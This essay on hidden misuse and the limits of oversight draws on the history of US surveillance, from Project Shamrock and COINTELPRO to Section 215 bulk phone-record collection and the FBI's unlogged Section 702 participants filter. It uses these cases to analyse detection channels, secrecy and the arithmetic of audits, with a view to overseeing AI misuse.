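# Hidden AI misuse and the limits of oversight

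## How harms come to light, and why some do not

Hidden misuse of artificial intelligence is misuse that the people it harms do not notice or cannot trace to its source. Covert surveillance, secret decryption of messages and quiet market manipulation are examples, and each can go on for years. Oversight of powerful organisations by legislatures, courts, regulators and auditors often relies on somebody getting hurt, knowing it and complaining. Political scientists and lawyers developed much of the theory about overseeing secret conduct before today's AI existed. They were studying spy agencies and government departments, but a good deal of the theory also applies to AI.

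Facial recognition, software that matches a face on camera against a store of known faces, can do harm both openly and in secret. Lu, in *How the Law Can Tame Artificial Intelligence*, describes a system that shops used to detect shoplifters and that disproportionately misidentified women and people of colour. Suppose a guard stops a shopper because of a false match. She knows who stopped her, where and when, and that she stole nothing, so she can complain. Now suppose the shop doesn't stop her, but uses the same system to log her visits and sells the log to an insurer. She does not know that the software matched her face, that a log exists, who bought it, or whether it affected the price of her next policy. The shop and the insurer know all of this. Lu points out that trade secret law often protects such systems, which leaves victims with "no way to detect or trace the harm".

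Harm is hidden when the people affected cannot perceive it, or cannot trace it to its cause, without information that the wrongdoer holds. Harm is overt when they notice it and can complain about it. The distinction is not always clear. If a guard stops a shopper because of a false match by software, but doesn't mention the software, she will complain about the guard while the faulty system goes on producing false matches.

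Wrongdoing comes to light through seven detection channels: victims, auditors, insiders, outside researchers, journalists, rivals and the wrongdoer's own reports. Overt harm can surface through any of them, but victims cannot report harm that is hidden from them. Victims are usually the largest and most motivated of these groups, and losing their reports also weakens the other channels, which depend on victims and on each other. A journalist usually needs a source, for example, and a researcher needs data that someone has to release or collect.

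### Three kinds of hiddenness

Some harms stay hidden because the act is secret. A person whose phone an agency taps loses her privacy without noticing. Sometimes the act leaves visible traces, but its effect is spread too thinly for anyone to notice. A pricing program that adds two cents to each of 50 million purchases takes $1 million, and no buyer has a reason to check the receipt closely. Sometimes people notice the effect but can't see its cause. A rejected job applicant knows she didn't get the job, but not that a screening model marked her down, or why.

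*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021), a study of AI and European law, names two of the resulting difficulties. The "knowledge gap problem" is that individual harm from AI often goes unnoticed because the systems are opaque, and that a person who suspects harm may be unable to prove what caused it. This covers both the tapped phone and the rejected applicant. The "threshold problem" is that the harm to each person may be too small to justify the cost of a challenge. Nearly all of the 50 million buyers would still do nothing if they were told about their two cents, so exposure alone does not end a thinly spread harm. Smuha looks to environmental law for solutions, including access to the courts without proof of individual harm. The American rule of standing, by contrast, requires a person to show an injury of their own before a court will hear the case.

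How a harm is hidden also affects who can find it. Finding a secret act generally takes somebody with access, such as an insider or an inspector. If prices are public, a researcher or competitor patient enough to collect them can find a small overcharge spread across many customers without a leak. When people feel an effect but can't identify its cause, their complaints are still evidence once somebody pools and compares them. A thousand rejected applications, for example, may show a pattern that no single rejection could.

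### Fire alarms and police patrols

Scholars long complained that the US Congress neglected to check the government agencies it had created. In the 1960s, one called oversight "the neglected function". McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) argued in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* that Congress did oversee the agencies, but by a method its critics had not counted.

They distinguished two kinds of oversight, and Johnson (2003), in *Governing in the Absence of Angels*, quotes their definitions. In police-patrol oversight, Congress, at its own initiative, "examines a sample of executive agency activities", both to find violations and to discourage them by making its scrutiny visible. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures instead of examining agencies itself. These let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse it of violating the law's intent, and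 seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress. The comparison is to a city that puts alarm boxes on street corners and sends a fire engine when someone pulls one.

Legislators may prefer alarms to patrols partly because someone else does the monitoring. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) defines a fire alarm as a reliable notice of bad performance that takes little or none of the boss's own resources. An agency that expects an alarm may also stay in line without anyone raising one. *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill, 2025) describes the argument that members who want re-election favour a system that alerts them to the violations their constituents and interest groups care about most. A patrol would spend much of its time on matters that no voter has raised.

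Legislators' preference for alarms over patrols can change. Johnson reports later data from the political scientist Joel Aberbach in which patrols had overtaken alarms in more recent Congresses, at least in domestic policy. Aberbach attributed the shift to voters' loss of faith in government during the 1970s and 1980s, which made hunting for waste a way for legislators to win credit.

Fire alarms can fail even where nothing is secret, because the people who pull them have interests of their own. Cameron and Gordon describe a model by the economist Canice Prendergast in which an agency's clients complain when it refuses them a benefit but stay silent when it grants one they should not have had. Students do the same with grades. So when an error favours the only witness, nobody raises the alarm. The opposite failure occurs when a witness with extreme views raises the alarm so often that the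 overseer stops listening.

Secret conduct poses a more basic problem, because hardly anyone is in a position to raise the alarm. Grossman and Simon (2008), in *And Congress Shall Know the Truth*, apply the 1984 distinction to spy agencies and conclude that Congress "has few outsiders on whom it can rely to pull the fire alarm". They interviewed Bob Graham, a former chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, who called intelligence "a black box" without the journalists, interest groups and academics who watch the rest of government. He contrasted it with Walter Reed, the military hospital whose failings reporters from *The Washington Post* had recently exposed. Reporters cannot interview the subjects of a wiretap nobody has heard of, as they can a hospital's patients. On Grossman and Simon's account, that leaves leaks and whistleblowers (insiders who report wrongdoing to someone able to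 act on it), in a profession that treats both as a serious breach.

The incentives that lead legislators to rely on complaints also discourage them from routinely inspecting activities whose harms are too well hidden for anyone to complain about. Zegart's *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* quotes a 1996 finding by the House Intelligence Committee that the effect of intelligence work on most citizens is "largely unfelt or unseen", so a member who masters the subject has little to show voters. In 2005 that committee held 23 hearings, including secret ones, compared with 77 for the House committee on energy and commerce and 104 for the one on foreign affairs. Zegart grants that hearing counts miss informal staff work and any misconduct deterred by the prospect of a hearing, but more than eighty interviews with officials, legislators and staff also suggested that oversight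 was weak.

Overseers on patrol also depend on the people they oversee for information. Mary Sturtevant, then on the staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote in 1992 that secrecy made the committee "especially reliant" on information from the agencies it hoped to oversee (reprinted in the Federation of American Scientists' *A Candid Look at the Senate Intelligence Committee*, 2013). Former senator Mike DeWine said of intelligence officials, "They answer your questions, but you have to ask the right questions" (quoted in Grossman and Simon).

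### How deep a secret goes

People can ask about a secret only if they suspect that it exists. Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, builds a theory of government secrets on this point, starting from an idea of the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele. An employee who knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her performance faces a shallow secret. She doesn't know what was said, but she can ask, press for an answer or look elsewhere. If she has no idea that the meeting took place, the secret is deep, and vigilance or cleverness won't help her because it never occurs to her to search. Unredacted's blog post *What is Deep Secrecy* (2010) makes the same point about freedom-of-information law, whose users can hardly request a record that they do not know exists.

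Scheppele had in mind two private parties, one keeping a secret from the other. In a government, some officials know the secret, others know part of it, and the public may know nothing. Pozen therefore treats a secret's depth as a matter of degree, measured by how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and how soon they know it.

The running example is a CIA plot to kill a foreign prime minister, known only to the agency and a few White House officials. Each additional person who learns of it makes a leak more likely, but who learns of it can matter more than how many do. More CIA officers would have the same training and habits of secrecy, whereas a few Justice Department lawyers would have a duty to enforce the law, which forbids assassination, and might object or take their concerns to other officials. If the president then announces that the prime minister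 must go "by any means necessary", outsiders could start to guess at the plot. Timing also matters, because people may be able to stop a plan they learn of beforehand but can only assign blame afterwards.

Deep secrets and hidden harms overlap, but even a fairly shallow secret can hide harm from its victims. Everyone may know that an agency taps phones, which makes the programme a fairly shallow secret, but each person may still have no way to learn whether the agency taps hers. This limits Pozen's main remedy, which is for governments to make their secrets less deep without revealing the contents, for instance by disclosing in general terms that a secret exists. Legislators and journalists could then ask better questions, but the disclosure would not help an individual victim find out that she is one.

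### What fines and audits can do

Some simple arithmetic shows how much rides on detection. A wrongdoer who weighs costs against gains compares the gain with the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine:

expected penalty = *p* × *F*

If a firm can make $1 million by cheating and has a 2% chance of getting caught, a $1 million fine costs it only $20,000 on average. The fine would have to be $50 million, or 50 times the gain, for the expected penalty to match the gain. With a 50% chance of detection, a fine of twice the gain would be enough. No firm can pay more than it has, so when the chance of detection is low enough, no fine can deter cheating. Hidden harm lowers that chance because no victim knows to report it.

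The chance of detection, *p*, is also unknown. Ten convictions in a year could mean 20 offenders and a 50% chance of detection, or 500 offenders and a 2% chance. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats*, an economics paper on monitoring, makes the general point that very different levels of misconduct can produce the same count when outsiders see only the detections. A company division that reports few violations may have little misconduct or poor monitoring, and someone would have to estimate the undetected misconduct to tell which.

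Random audits are a way to raise *p* without waiting for a complaint. If a share *q* of all records shows misuse, one record drawn at random is clean with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* such records are all clean with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. So the chance that the audit turns up at least one case is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

With misuse in 1 record out of 1,000, an audit of 3,000 records has about a 95% chance of finding some. The size of the whole archive hardly matters so long as it is much larger than the sample. The rarity of the misuse matters a great deal:

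| Share of records with misuse | 300 records checked | 3,000 checked | 30,000 checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 95% | over 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% |

US agencies already use sampling on a large scale to find improper payments, meaning money that the government should not have paid out or paid in the wrong amount. Many of these are the errors that go unreported in Prendergast's model, since a recipient who gets too much has little reason to report it. Auditors check a sample of the previous year's payments, and Ban and Hill report a total of $247 billion in improper payments for the 2022 fiscal year. The audits have not eliminated the problem, and the average rate across audited programmes was 4.0% in 2005 and 5.9% in 2021. Congressional hearings on improper payments lowered an agency's rate in later years, but only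 slightly. Rates even appeared to rise in the year of a hearing, which Ban and Hill attribute to officials looking harder, so here too the increase may have reflected better monitoring.

A random audit can show an organisation that misuse exists and still be unlikely to catch any particular person responsible. Suppose an archive holds a million records and one employee has made a single improper search. A random sample of 3,000 records has a 0.3% chance of including it, so by the first formula the penalty would have to exceed 300 times the employee's gain to deter the search. Catching individuals requires either checking far more records or targeting suspicious patterns.

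The audit formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every instance of misuse they read. If reviewers miss half of the bad records they read, the 95% chance of detection falls to about 78%. The most important assumption is that the records are complete and accurate. If improper searches are never logged, *q* is zero in the log, and the auditor cannot find them however many records they read. The organisation under audit usually controls the audit trail, the record of who did what with a system, and it may have failed to keep one or may have reason to alter it.

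This section compares ten cases, some older than AI and some from 2025 and 2026. The questions for each are who could have seen the harm, who did see it, how long that took, and what changed afterwards. If ordinary complaints and routine inspections exposed most of the misuse, more of the existing oversight may be enough. If most of it came to light through leaks or accidents, the case for a different kind of oversight is stronger.

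## US surveillance from Project Shamrock to Snowden

Between August 1945 and May 1975, American telegraph companies secretly gave the US government copies of millions of international telegrams. The Army started the programme, code-named Shamrock, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, ran it from 1952. *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, a staff report from the Senate's Church Committee investigation of 1975 and 1976, says Shamrock was probably the largest government interception programme affecting Americans up to that time. In the programme's last two or three years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

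The companies suspected from the start that they were breaking the law, and their lawyers advised them not to take part. Army officers who visited them in August 1945 said that executives also feared exposure by the communications workers' union, which had often reported minor infractions. Only two or three people in each company knew of the arrangement. Defence secretaries assured the companies in 1947 and 1949 that they would not face prosecution. The companies apparently never asked for such assurances again, or for a promise that the NSA would leave Americans' telegrams alone.

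In 1967 the Army asked the NSA to look for foreign influence on antiwar and civil rights groups, and other agencies began sending it the names of Americans to watch. About 1,200 American names had appeared on this watch list by 1973, some 950 of them from the FBI. The Church Committee found no evidence of significant foreign control over the people on it. From 1969 the watch list had the code name Minaret and special secrecy rules. The NSA normally gave each intercepted message a serial number and filed it. Under Minaret, it left its own name off reports about Americans, gave the reports no serial numbers and kept them out of the regular files. An inspector who sampled the regular files would probably have found no trace of the programme, however large the sample.

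The FBI went beyond surveillance with COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", a set of secret operations to disrupt domestic groups that ran from 1956 to 1971. The targets ranged from the Communist Party and the Ku Klux Klan to Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference and student protesters. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) counts 2,370 approved actions. Agents sent anonymous letters accusing people's spouses of infidelity, contacted employers to get targets fired, and falsely labelled members of violent groups as police informers. One FBI office reported that its letter to an activist's husband had "contributed very strongly" to the end of the marriage. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) notes that a victim "may never suspect that his misfortunes are the intended result" of government action.

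### How the programmes came to light

A burglary exposed the FBI's COINTELPRO programmes. Betty Medsger, the *Washington Post* reporter who broke the story, told KQED that activists had long heard rumours of spies in their movements but had no evidence. On 8 March 1971 a group of them broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent copies of its files to journalists and others. Some of the papers carried the caption "COINTELPRO", a word that nobody outside the FBI knew. Carl Stern, an NBC reporter, could now ask for the other COINTELPRO files by name, and he sued for them under freedom-of-information law. The Justice Department released documents to him in late 1973. The FBI had closed the programmes seven weeks after the burglary, citing security. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), the FBI never caught the burglars, whom Medsger named in a 2014 book.

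Some of the FBI's overseers had known part of this for years. The FBI's briefing papers for a House appropriations subcommittee described its operations against the Communist Party, and the paper for 1963 referred to "disruptive techniques and psychological warfare". The Church Committee found no record that any official who received such information asked for more. One former attorney general testified that he had been too busy to know what the FBI was doing, and another that he could not have stopped it. The FBI took the officials' silence as permission, but it had not told them about its most harmful techniques, and it could not show that it had told any outsider about its programmes against black and student groups.

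Minaret ended because of criminal trials. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups, and judges had begun making prosecutors disclose surveillance of defendants. The following year the government dropped one prosecution rather than reveal details of Minaret's watch list. Henry Petersen, a senior Justice Department official, learned of the list while inquiring about surveillance of defendants. The attorney general then questioned the list's legality, and the NSA stopped taking Americans' names that autumn. The public did not learn of Minaret for another two years.

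Shamrock was the hardest to find. In *Recollections from the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA*, Snider (1999) describes the search, which he began as a 30-year-old lawyer on the committee's staff. Congress's research service could give him only one paragraph about the NSA from a government manual and an inaccurate magazine article. The two Senate committees that funded the NSA each had only one staff member cleared to know about the agency, and neither of them had heard of any wrongdoing. Retired NSA employees complained to him about parking spaces and false time sheets.

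In May 1975, the committee received a copy of the "family jewels", a list of past misconduct that the CIA had compiled from its own staff's reports. Two entries concerned the NSA, and one mentioned an office in New York for copying telegrams. Snider asked the NSA about it and waited weeks for an answer. The agency offered to brief only two senators, and briefed the committee's staff only after a leak to *The New York Times* in August. By then the defence secretary had ended the programme. An NSA official told Snider that it had produced little of value.

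The committee published its findings in November over President Ford's objections. Four months later the Defense Department told Snider that an NSA employee had come across a file on Shamrock, and in April nine more documents turned up in the National Archives, containing much of the detail about the companies' early fears. Snider found the timing "highly suspicious". His investigation was as close as Congress could get to police-patrol oversight, but it still depended on a passing mention in another agency's admission, a leak to the press and the NSA's own search of its files.

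### The overseers that Congress created

Before 1975, two Senate subcommittees supervised the CIA in rare closed meetings, typically with only the chairman and the agency's director attending, and nobody kept a record. The Senate Historical Office's *The Senate Creates the Select Committee on Intelligence* (2026) describes how Senator Mike Mansfield proposed a dedicated committee in 1953 and lost the vote 59 to 27 in 1956. After the Church hearings, the Senate created one in May 1976, and the House followed in 1977. Senators could serve on the Senate committee for only eight years, a limit meant to keep them from becoming the agencies' defenders.

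In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which required the government to get a warrant from a new court before wiretapping people in the United States for foreign intelligence. *The Church Committee Hearings & the FISA Court*, by Epsley-Jones and Frenzel, traces this court to the committee's revelations. Its members are ordinary federal judges, but they sit in secret and usually hear only the government's side.

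In April 1976 the Justice Department also set up a review to notify COINTELPRO targets if the FBI's action against them had been improper, might have done real harm, and was still unknown to them. Those people could then complain, but the department decided which actions counted as improper.

### Telephone records in bulk

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect Americans' telephone records without going to the FISA Court. In May 2006 the court began approving the collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government demand business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The government argued that all the records were relevant, because it could not know in advance which of them would lead to a terrorist.

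The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not callers' names or what they said, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases. Analysts could search them only with a phone number they had reason to link to terrorism. From that number they could move to its contacts, then to the contacts' contacts, then one step further. If every number had 75 contacts that no other number shared, the third step alone would reach 75 × 75 × 75, or about 422,000 numbers. In defending the programme, the NSA pointed out that it had used fewer than 300 starting numbers in 2012.

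Unlike in Shamrock's day, several bodies had the job of watching the agency, and most of them knew about the programme.

**The FISA Court** knew the most about the programme, which about fifteen of its judges renewed more than thirty times between 2006 and 2013. But the judges relied on the government's sworn descriptions and had no staff to inspect the NSA's computers. In January 2009 they learned that some of those descriptions had been false from the beginning.

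The NSA kept an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts, and every day its computers flagged any incoming records that matched. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court found that only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list, about 11%, had met the required standard of suspicion. The NSA had been breaking the court's rules since the collection first came under the court's authority nearly three years earlier. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re production of tangible things from [redacted information]*, several officials had sworn that the agency was following those rules.

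The government, not a judge, discovered this. According to a memorandum by the U.S. government (2009), Justice Department lawyers asked about the list after a briefing at the NSA on 9 January 2009. A further report by the U.S. government (2009) shows that the court received its first written notice six days later. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) then demanded the name of every official who had known. Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, replied in a sworn declaration that staff had thought the rule covered only searches of stored records, and that no single person had fully understood how the system worked. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the NSA's reading of his court's orders "strains credulity" and that its privacy safeguards had "never functioned effectively".

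For some months the NSA had to ask the court before searching with a particular number, except in emergencies. By October Walton had renewed the programme and let trained NSA staff share results more widely. The court could punish a breach once it knew of one, but it knew only what the government reported. The court also approved the collection for seven years before any of its judges wrote a full opinion explaining why the law allowed it. That opinion came in August 2013, after the leak.

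The intelligence committees also knew about the programme and the 2009 violations, but had difficulty telling anyone else. The Justice Department prepared classified papers on the programme in 2009 and 2011 for members of Congress to read before they voted to renew Section 215. In 2011 the leaders of the House committee did not pass the paper on to the rest of the House, though they offered briefings. Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate committee, warned that year that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the law, but he could not say what that interpretation was.

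At a public hearing on 12 March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden had sent him the question the day before. Clapper later called his answer "clearly erroneous" and said he had not been thinking of the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. Wyden and his colleagues on the Senate Intelligence Committee already knew about that program, so the answer misled mainly the public, and secrecy rules kept the senators from correcting it.

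**Inspectors general**, the internal watchdogs of government departments, could read secret files. The NSA's inspector general reviewed the programme in 2006 and judged its controls adequate overall, though he recommended more of them. At the time, the alert list already violated the rules. In July 2009 five inspectors general reported on the surveillance that Bush had authorised. Several former officials refused to speak to them, and the inspectors had no power to compel them. The public version of the report referred to the phone records only as part of "Other Intelligence Activities".

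The ordinary courts never got that far. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a different law, Section 702. That law, under which the FBI later carried out improper searches, allowed warrantless collection of the communications of foreigners abroad from 2008 until it lapsed in June 2026. The plaintiffs often spoke to foreigners who were likely targets, and some had begun flying abroad to meet their contacts instead of telephoning.

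The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or was certain to. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that they had to assume the government would target their contacts, choose Section 702 to do it, get the FISA Court's approval and succeed in the interception, and that they would be party to the conversations it intercepted. He called this chain of assumptions too speculative and said that the plaintiffs had inflicted the cost of the flights on themselves. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the interception was as likely as most things that people predict from common sense. The European Court of Human Rights, by contrast, sometimes hears such cases without proof that the applicant was a target.

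Alito answered the worry that nobody could ever sue by pointing to criminal defendants, whom prosecutors would have to notify before using evidence from Section 702. The government's lawyer had told the Court the same thing. But prosecutors had read this duty so narrowly that they had notified no one in the five years since the law passed. They sent the first notice in October 2013, after the Supreme Court had decided the case.

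### Drake, Snowden and the official channels

Insiders were the remaining means of detecting misuse. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, tried nearly every approved route before going to the press. After 2001 he took his concerns about warrantless surveillance and a wasteful data-analysis project to his superiors, the NSA's inspector general and staff of the intelligence committees. He was also a main source for a Defense Department audit, which largely supported the complaint about waste but remained mostly secret. In 2006 he began talking to a reporter at *The Baltimore Sun*. FBI agents searched his home the next year, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten crimes, five of them under the Espionage Act. He faced up to 35 years in prison. The case collapsed in 2011, when he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding authorised use of a computer, and received a year's probation.

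Drake had already gone to the press by the time prosecutors acted, and they did not charge him for complaining through official channels. But the FBI also searched the homes of the four people who had signed the original complaint to the Defense Department's inspector general, and prosecutors charged none of them. John Crane, a former senior official in the inspector general's office, later alleged that his colleagues had passed the complainants' names to the Justice Department. NSA employees who followed the case had reason to doubt that official channels were safe.

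Edward Snowden, a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii, said that Drake's treatment had influenced him. He gave journalists a large number of secret documents, and on 5 June 2013 *The Guardian* published a FISA Court order requiring a Verizon subsidiary to hand over all its customers' call records daily. By then the programme had run for nearly twelve years, seven of them with the court's approval.

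President Obama said Snowden could have raised his concerns in other ways. The law let contractors take an urgent concern to an inspector general and then to the intelligence committees, but it gave them little protection against losing their jobs. Obama's 2012 order protecting intelligence whistleblowers did not clearly cover contractors either. Snowden says he raised his worries with more than ten colleagues and managers. The NSA found one relevant email, in which he asked whether a presidential order could override a statute. The House Intelligence Committee reported in 2016 that it had found no evidence of any official complaint.

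Even if Snowden had filed a formal complaint, it would probably have achieved little. A complaint about the alert list might have worked, because the NSA was breaking a rule and the court would have wanted to know. But Snowden objected to what the rules allowed. The official channels led to committees and inspectors who already knew about the programme, and to officials who thought it lawful. None of them could have raised the question publicly without the government's permission.

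### What the programme was worth, and what changed

The programme's defenders could point to the approval of all three branches of government. Congress had renewed the law, judges had repeatedly signed the orders, and the government had reported its own violations in 2009. Defenders also argued that the records might have helped find one of the September 11 hijackers, who had telephoned a safe house in Yemen from San Diego. In 2013 Alexander said that NSA surveillance had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots or other events, but he later conceded that the phone records had made a difference in only one or two.

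The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch, studied the secret evidence and reported in January 2014. EPIC's *Oversight Board Calls for End of NSA Telephone Records Program* (2014) quotes its conclusion that the programme had "not proven useful in identifying unknown terrorists or terrorist plots". The board found one case in seven years of records in which they had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack. Three of its five members also concluded that the programme lacked "a viable legal foundation", as EFF (2014) reported. The other two disagreed on the law. One, Elisebeth Collins Cook, also thought the majority had measured usefulness too narrowly, because records that rule out a domestic link to a plot are valuable too. The board saw no evidence of bad faith by the officials involved.

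Disclosure also did harm. Clapper called Snowden's leak the most damaging theft of intelligence in American history. The House committee said he took 1.5 million documents, most of which had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. Outsiders cannot check most of the damage claims because the evidence is secret. The claims are more plausible for the documents on foreign spying than for those on the phone records program, which by the board's account had achieved little that exposure could undo.

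The leak changed which challenges the courts could hear. The American Civil Liberties Union was a customer of the Verizon subsidiary named in the published order, so it could show that the NSA had its records, and it sued within a week. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the ACLU had standing and that Section 215 had never authorised the programme. Another challenger, Larry Klayman, had persuaded a judge in Washington that the collection was probably unconstitutional, but he lost that ruling on appeal in August 2015 because he was a customer of Verizon Wireless, which the leaked order did not name.

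In early 2015, the oversight board reviewed its recommendations and listed its advice to end the programme as "not implemented", according to Common Dreams (2015). That June, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which left the records with phone companies and required the NSA to get the FISA Court's approval for each search term. The act also required the court to appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government in novel cases, unless it found a reason not to, and required the government to publish or summarise the court's important opinions. Bulk collection stopped that November. In 2018, the NSA disclosed that phone companies had sent it records it had no right to receive under the new system, and it deleted all the records collected since 2015. It shut the system down the following year.

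In 2020 a federal appeals court in California ruled that the original programme had broken the law and might have been unconstitutional. The appeal came from Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver whom a jury had convicted of sending money to Somali militants. He had learned of the NSA's part in his case only after the verdict, when officials defending the programme that Snowden had exposed publicly presented the case as its main success. The judges let his conviction stand because they found that the phone records had not tainted the evidence at his trial.

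## Searches that left no record: Section 702, 2024 to 2026

Section 702, the warrantless surveillance law at issue in *Clapper*, let the government target only foreigners whom officials reasonably believed to be abroad and expected to have foreign intelligence, such as information about terrorism or a foreign government. Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence sent the FISA Court their rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching the messages collected. The court decided whether to approve those rules but never saw the individual targets. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 article in the *Texas Law Review*, describes two ways the government collected messages. The NSA copied some messages as they crossed the internet's main cables, and the government got others from companies that stored them, such as Google.

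If an American emailed a target, the government collected that email too. It could not target her, but its analysts could search for her messages later. A query is a search of messages already collected, using a term such as a name, email address or phone number. A US person query uses a term that identifies an American citizen, permanent resident or organisation. The analyst must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and design the search to return little else. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) describes such a query as a "further, post-acquisition intrusion" on somebody who was never a target. The American is unlikely to learn that her correspondent was a target, that the government kept her email or that anyone searched for it.

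The FBI had a poor record with these searches. The Brennan Center for Justice's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing from a legal institute that wants a warrant requirement, lists baseless searches for protesters, members of Congress, journalists and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Software design was partly to blame, because until the summer of 2021 an FBI search covered Section 702 messages unless the employee opted out. The bureau ran about 3.2 million US person queries in the first half of that year, nearly all from a few large batches that one user ran to find possible victims of a Russian cyberattack. It ran about 223,000 in the second half, after the default changed.

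### The 2024 reform

In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for two years and tightened the FBI's rules. Before running a US person query, an employee now had to write down the facts that justified it and get approval from a supervisor or a lawyer. Searches for politicians or journalists needed the FBI deputy director's approval. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) also lists emergency exceptions, mandatory training, escalating penalties for improper searches and a published yearly count. The act banned most searches made only to find evidence of a crime. Many of these rules were already FBI policy.

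The Justice Department had to audit every US person query within 180 days. Its lawyers had previously checked samples, and they reached some small field offices only once every four years. Checking every query removes the risk that a sample will miss a rare abuse. A team of seven FBI auditors also began reviewing every query. Both teams worked from the records that the FBI's computers made when an employee ran a query.

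### The participants filter

One of the FBI's main systems for storing intercepted messages had included a "participants filter" since 2014. An analyst might search for a foreign suspect's email address and get 3,000 messages. The filter listed the people who had been in contact with targets, and a drop-down version showed how often each appeared. The analyst could pick an American from the list and read only her messages. The system did not require a reason or log the search, although it would have done both if he had typed her address into the main search box.

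Justice Department reviewers noticed the filter in August 2024 while inspecting an FBI field office. In February 2025 the department decided that each use of the filter was a new query, and the FBI switched it off later that month. By then it had been running for about a decade. Congress had required a record of every US person query term since 2018, and the stricter rules of the 2024 act had been in force for ten months. This police-patrol oversight worked only because somebody looked at the software, since an audit of the log could not have revealed the filter.

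The FISA Court addressed the filter in an opinion dated 18 March 2025, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published that September (ODNI, 2025). The opinion records the conclusion that picking participants produced new queries and "did not merely involve the sorting of the results of previous queries". The court also wrote that the FBI "seems to be improving" at applying the general standard for queries, and approved the programme for another year. The FBI then rebuilt the filter and turned it back on. Each use now prompts the employee for a reason and leaves a record.

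It is hard to establish how much harm the old filter did. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) calls the privacy risk "minimal", because the filter almost always showed messages that the first search had already returned. This argument has some merit, since the analyst in the example was free to read all 3,000 messages, and with the filter he would read fewer messages from people who did not interest him. But the filter also let him single out an American in seconds, and Congress wanted that step to require a written reason and a second person's approval. His first search needed no such approval, because it named only a foreigner.

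Justice Department lawyers thought that most, but not necessarily all, filter searches would have met the standard for a query if the original search had. They found no sign that anyone had used the filter for improper searches about Americans. That is weak reassurance, because the FBI had kept no record of how often employees used the filter or whom they picked.

### What the official figures leave out

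The FBI reported 5,518 US person queries for the year to November 2024 and 7,413 for the following year, according to a letter to Congress described in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). It had reported 119,383 for 2022 and 57,094 for 2023.

The 2024 figure leaves out every search made through the filter, and the 2025 figure leaves out those made before the FBI switched it off. If press accounts of the court's 2026 ruling are right, the 2025 figure also omits searches made with similar tools. The totals count distinct search terms, so an address that analysts searched for 50 times counts once. They also cover only queries that the FBI itself identified as being about Americans. Some of the rise in 2025 may come from better recording, because uses of the rebuilt filter now count.

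The fall since 2022 could still be real, because the filter existed in 2022 and 2023 too, and its searches were missing from those totals as well. But the comparison would mislead if employees turned to the filter as the rules for ordinary queries got stricter, and nobody can now check whether they did.

The compliance rate has the same weakness. The Justice Department's audits found that 98.66% of the FBI's US person queries followed the rules in the first year of the 2024 act, and a government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), gives 98.9%. Both figures cover only the queries that the FBI identified and the department reviewed. If the log held 6,000 queries and 60 were improper, the compliance rate would be 99%. If employees also ran 2,000 unlogged searches and a tenth of those were improper, the true rate would be about 97%. With 20,000 unlogged searches, a tenth of them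 improper, it would be about 92%. The actual number of unlogged searches is unknown.

Even so, the evidence of improvement is fairly good for ordinary queries. Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) reported the Justice Department inspector general's conclusion that the FBI no longer seemed to be engaged in the "widespread noncompliant querying" of a few years earlier. The inspector general relied on the FBI's and the department's own oversight reports, not an independent count. But the rule changes ought to have reduced violations. For example, lawyers began approving every batch of searches, and improper batches, which had accounted for tens of thousands of violations between 2019 and 2021, nearly disappeared.

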